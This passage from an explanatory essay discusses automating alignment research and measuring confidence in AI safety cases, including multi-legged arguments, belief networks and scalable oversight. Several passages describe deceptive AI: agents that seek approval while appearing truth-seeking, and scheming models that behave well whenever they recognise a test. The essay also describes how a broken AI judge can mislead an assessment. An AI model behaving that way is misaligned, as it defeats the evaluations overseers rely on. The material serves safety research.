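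Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them research and debate a question like whether to release a model. To test the training, developers could withhold everything written after 2020 and see whether the agents discover the main results of later years. The agents' advice only has to be better than the conclusions people would reach without it.

This argument answers the simplest version of the worry, since a teacher can mark a proof they couldn't have found, and a student can end up knowing more than the teacher. It works less well against subtle errors. One commenter pointed out that critics use "slop" to mean work that is hard to distinguish from good work. Clymer replied that agents would learn to find such flaws to the extent that people can identify them. People may identify few of them on tasks that are hard to supervise.

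Advisers on the panel that differ only slightly in their training may share most of their assumptions, so a unanimous vote could have the same problem as the ten papers. Clymer also says that the proposal clearly fails if the agents are badly misaligned from the start. An agent that mainly wants approval would appear to seek the truth for as long as that was the best way to get approval. The safety assessment would thus depend on agents that had already passed a safety assessment, as in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise.

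A more modest case for automation is that agents could free up researchers' time, even if people still make the final judgement. Wen and colleagues argue that every hour a person spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on the vaguer, riskier problems that most need human judgement. Suppose well-specified work takes 80% of a team's time. If agents took over all of it, the team would have five times as long for everything else, or three times as long if checking the agents' work used up half the time saved.

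Leike adds that alignment researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, and that decisions requiring taste take up a very small part of their time. But a bad choice of benchmark, made in an afternoon, can spoil months of automated work. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems are much messier. The division of labour still seems sensible, as long as people use the time they gain to make the judgements that agents can't yet make reliably.

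### Putting a number on a safety case

Safety engineers have long tried to calculate how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied one such method, Assurance 2.0, to part of an argument that an AI model couldn't help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and the conclusion depended on all of them holding. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the researchers had to be 99.3% confident in each component.

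They used two methods to calculate the probability that all seven components hold. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.993⁷, or about 95%, if the components are independent. Adding up the doubts gives 7 × 0.7%, or 4.9%, which also leaves about 95%. The two results move further apart as confidence in each component falls. At 90% confidence in each, multiplying gives 48% and adding the doubts leaves 30%. The lower figure is safe to use even when nobody knows how the components are related.

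Correlation has the opposite effect here from its effect on the ten papers. If a conclusion requires several findings to all be right, it helps if they tend to fail together, because they then also tend to hold together. But if each finding supports the conclusion separately, a common cause of failure removes the benefit of having more than one. An assessor therefore has to know how the findings support the conclusion before deciding whether correlation strengthens or weakens the case.

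Barrett and colleagues found it hard to get trustworthy numbers for the components of the argument, though trying to do so improved it. They had language models estimate probabilities in the role of experts, which makes the exercise easy to repeat but doesn't remove mistakes the models share. They also recommend having outsiders look for flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

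In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both give very low confidence for almost any large argument, whatever its structure. Their new method depends on why an argument has several parts. If the parts address the same circumstance by different means, adding them can raise confidence. If they cover different circumstances, the assessor combines them differently. People must check that the argument is logically sound and try hard to refute it before attaching numbers.

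This is a clear improvement in principle, but engineers have reason to be wary of such methods. Graydon and Holloway (2016), at NASA, reviewed earlier proposals and found that they could give implausible answers in some cases. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help justify putting a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the new method handles those cases correctly, but this is a weaker test than comparing a method's confidence figures with how often the systems later failed. They also cite the space shuttle Challenger as a warning, because its managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers worried about seals in cold weather.

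### Mapping what depends on what

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing another tool from safety cases, the Bayesian belief network. In this diagram, each circle represents an uncertain fact, and arrows show which facts affect which others. Each circle has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the facts that point to it. For the ten papers, the network would have a circle for the shared assumption with an arrow to each paper, and the result would be 17% instead of 0.1%.

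Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a small network to model two arguments in favour of a safety system. In one, engineers run the software on test cases, and a separate check, called an oracle, decides whether each output is right. In the other, they prove that the software matches its written specification. The arguments aren't independent, because a mistake in the specification may also lead to a mistake in the oracle. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. If the arguments had been independent and each had left 10% doubt, adding the second would have cut it to a tenth.

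They also found that a second argument entirely in the system's favour could sometimes leave people less confident than before. An invented AI example shows how. A team gives a model even odds of being safe and thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI judge is broken and passes everything. A working judge would pass a safe model on a short audit 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. The model passes, and the team's confidence rises to 83%.

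The team then runs a much longer audit, and the judge finds no faults. If the judge works, a safe model would get this result 10% of the time and an unsafe one 1% of the time. A broken judge would give every model this result. On its own, the result would have raised the team's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 64%. After the first pass, it lowers that confidence from 83% to 64%, because the most likely explanation is now that the judge is broken.

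A team that simply counted favourable results would have become more confident. Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts often face this problem. Their network describes an idealised system with six variables, while a body of alignment research could have thousands.

The larger difficulty is listing every source of doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) warn in *Assurance 2.0* that using a network adds doubts of its own, and that its users must also justify the claim that they have listed them all. It would be well worth having a research platform automatically record which datasets, judge models and training code each finding used. But the platform couldn't record an assumption that nobody has noticed, such as a mistaken theory of how models behave.

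### A few decisive experiments

With fewer pieces of evidence, there are fewer connections between them to get wrong, and a single experiment might even settle the question. Suppose again that the odds of scheming start even, and that a model that isn't scheming always passes a certain test while a scheming one passes 1% of the time. A single pass would leave a 1% chance of scheming, compared with 17% after the ten papers. But if the test relies on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and every model passes when it is false, the chance of scheming after a pass is 17% again. A decisive experiment therefore has to be one that a scheming model would rarely pass, and it can't rely on the doubtful assumption.

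Nobody has such a test for scheming, partly because a scheming model would have a reason to behave well whenever it recognised the test. An assessor could instead ask an agent to pick the most important papers from a large collection. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the assessor would then need a reason to trust the agent's choice, instead of a way to combine the evidence.

In a proposed variation called compactification, an agent would regularly write a few new papers meant to capture the findings of a large collection. A second agent would see only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the score would be the accuracy of its predictions. People could then read, say, five papers closely instead of skimming five hundred.

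This would make review easier, but a summary would score well for being faithful to the collection even if the collection is wrong. If all five hundred papers rest on a false assumption, a perfect summary will lead the second agent to the same false conclusions. The summary may still help if it makes the assumption easier for a person to notice. Bowkis and colleagues list the idea as future research and report no results for it.

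### Breaking the judgement into checkable parts

Scalable oversight, another family of remedies, uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim and narrow their disagreement to a point that a person can check. Other methods divide a task into smaller ones and combine the answers.

A safety assessment is hard to divide into questions that experts would agree on. For example, they would still disagree about how much an experiment on a small model with a planted fault reveals about the next commercial model. Dividing the work still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say that nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

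Putting the parts back together is harder. A proof's conclusion follows if every step is right, but each part of a safety assessment gives a probability, and these probabilities depend on one another. People could check ten parts correctly, one for each of the ten papers, and still reach a combined probability of 0.1% instead of 17%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to handle this.

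The results so far are mixed. In an earlier post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike reported that AI-written criticism helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided. But the task wasn't hard for people, and Leike suspected that the reviewers may not have been very careful. Leike says that Anthropic's scalable-oversight researchers concentrated on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 without making much progress. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so the methods had nothing to improve. If that guess is right, the failure is only weak evidence about tasks that do need reasoning, but correct answers for those tasks are scarce.

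Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong training could eventually help. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to evaluate fuzzy work, such as a research plan. But the one method tried in production made no measurable difference.

Researchers can test some of these remedies without waiting for a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts find easy to judge and other people find hard, so that the experts' answers show whether a method helps the others. They also suggest asking agents to predict sets of related events. An agent might estimate the chance that each of ten building projects in one city will finish late, and the chance that all ten will. If it treats the projects as independent, it will badly underestimate the chance that all ten finish late, because one strike could delay them all. Researchers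 will have a record of the error within months.
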